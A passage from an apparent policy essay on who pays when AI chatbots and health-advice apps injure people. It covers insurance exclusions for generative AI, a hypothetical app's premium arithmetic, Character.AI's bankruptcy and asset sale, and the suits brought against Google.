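Ordinary business insurance may not cover the damages. General liability insurance covers injuries but often excludes professional advice, while policies for software errors often exclude bodily injury. Loring and Sevener warn of similar gaps for AI discrimination claims and advise companies to negotiate specific AI coverage. Insurers are also adding explicit AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes general liability coverage for bodily injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R.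 Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other business policies, including professional liability insurance, which the company behind an advice app would be most likely to buy.

The exclusions are understandable, because insurers have little history from which to estimate losses, and one faulty model could injure customers of hundreds of policyholders at once. Insurers can write policies specifically for health AI, as Doctronic's malpractice coverage in Utah shows. Such policies would also give companies a reason to take precautions. In the earlier example, PillGuide answers two million questions a year and causes about $1,000,000 of harm a year without a database check and $300,000 with one. An insurer that knew this would charge at least $700,000 less for the safer app, which is more than the $150,000 the check costs. A start-up that can't afford even the lower premium is charging less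 for its answers than the harm they cause.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

People with claims against the company closest to the users may have trouble collecting if it runs out of money. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)).

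Lawsuits added to Character.AI's financial trouble, but the company would probably have run short of money without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of the court papers, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

The company's assets sold for a little over $52 million. The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Both sales needed the court's approval. Under the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the assets are to pass to buyers "free and clear" of existing claims,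 as far as the law allows. Anyone a bot injured before the sale would therefore have to seek payment from the bankrupt company's remaining money, not from the new owner. That money usually goes first to lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case.

Google has no such shortage of money. In September 2025, other families followed Megan Garcia in suing it alongside the start-up (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025)). The two companies agreed to settle several of these cases nine months before the bankruptcy, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The terms are confidential, so it isn't known how much of the money came from Google. The families also had reasons to sue Google besides its wealth, such as its alleged part in developing the app. But a plaintiff's lawyer with a plausible claim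 against both a struggling start-up and its wealthy supplier will naturally pursue both. When a start-up files for bankruptcy, the court's automatic pause on lawsuits generally protects only the start-up, so a case against the supplier can continue.

Character.AI's chief executive also wrote that the company had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. The company is therefore in much the same position as PillGuide's start-up in the open-weight variant. Someone injured by one of these newer bots could seek damages from whichever company trained the original model, but the claim would be much weaker than the families' case against Google.

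A developer that sells access through an API can protect itself and patients by requiring health customers to show proof of insurance at sign-up, much as landlords require it of commercial tenants. Joint liability would give the developer a strong reason to do this, because it might have to pay an uninsured start-up's share of the damages. A company that lets anyone download its model could put the same requirement in its license, but it would rarely know whether users had complied.
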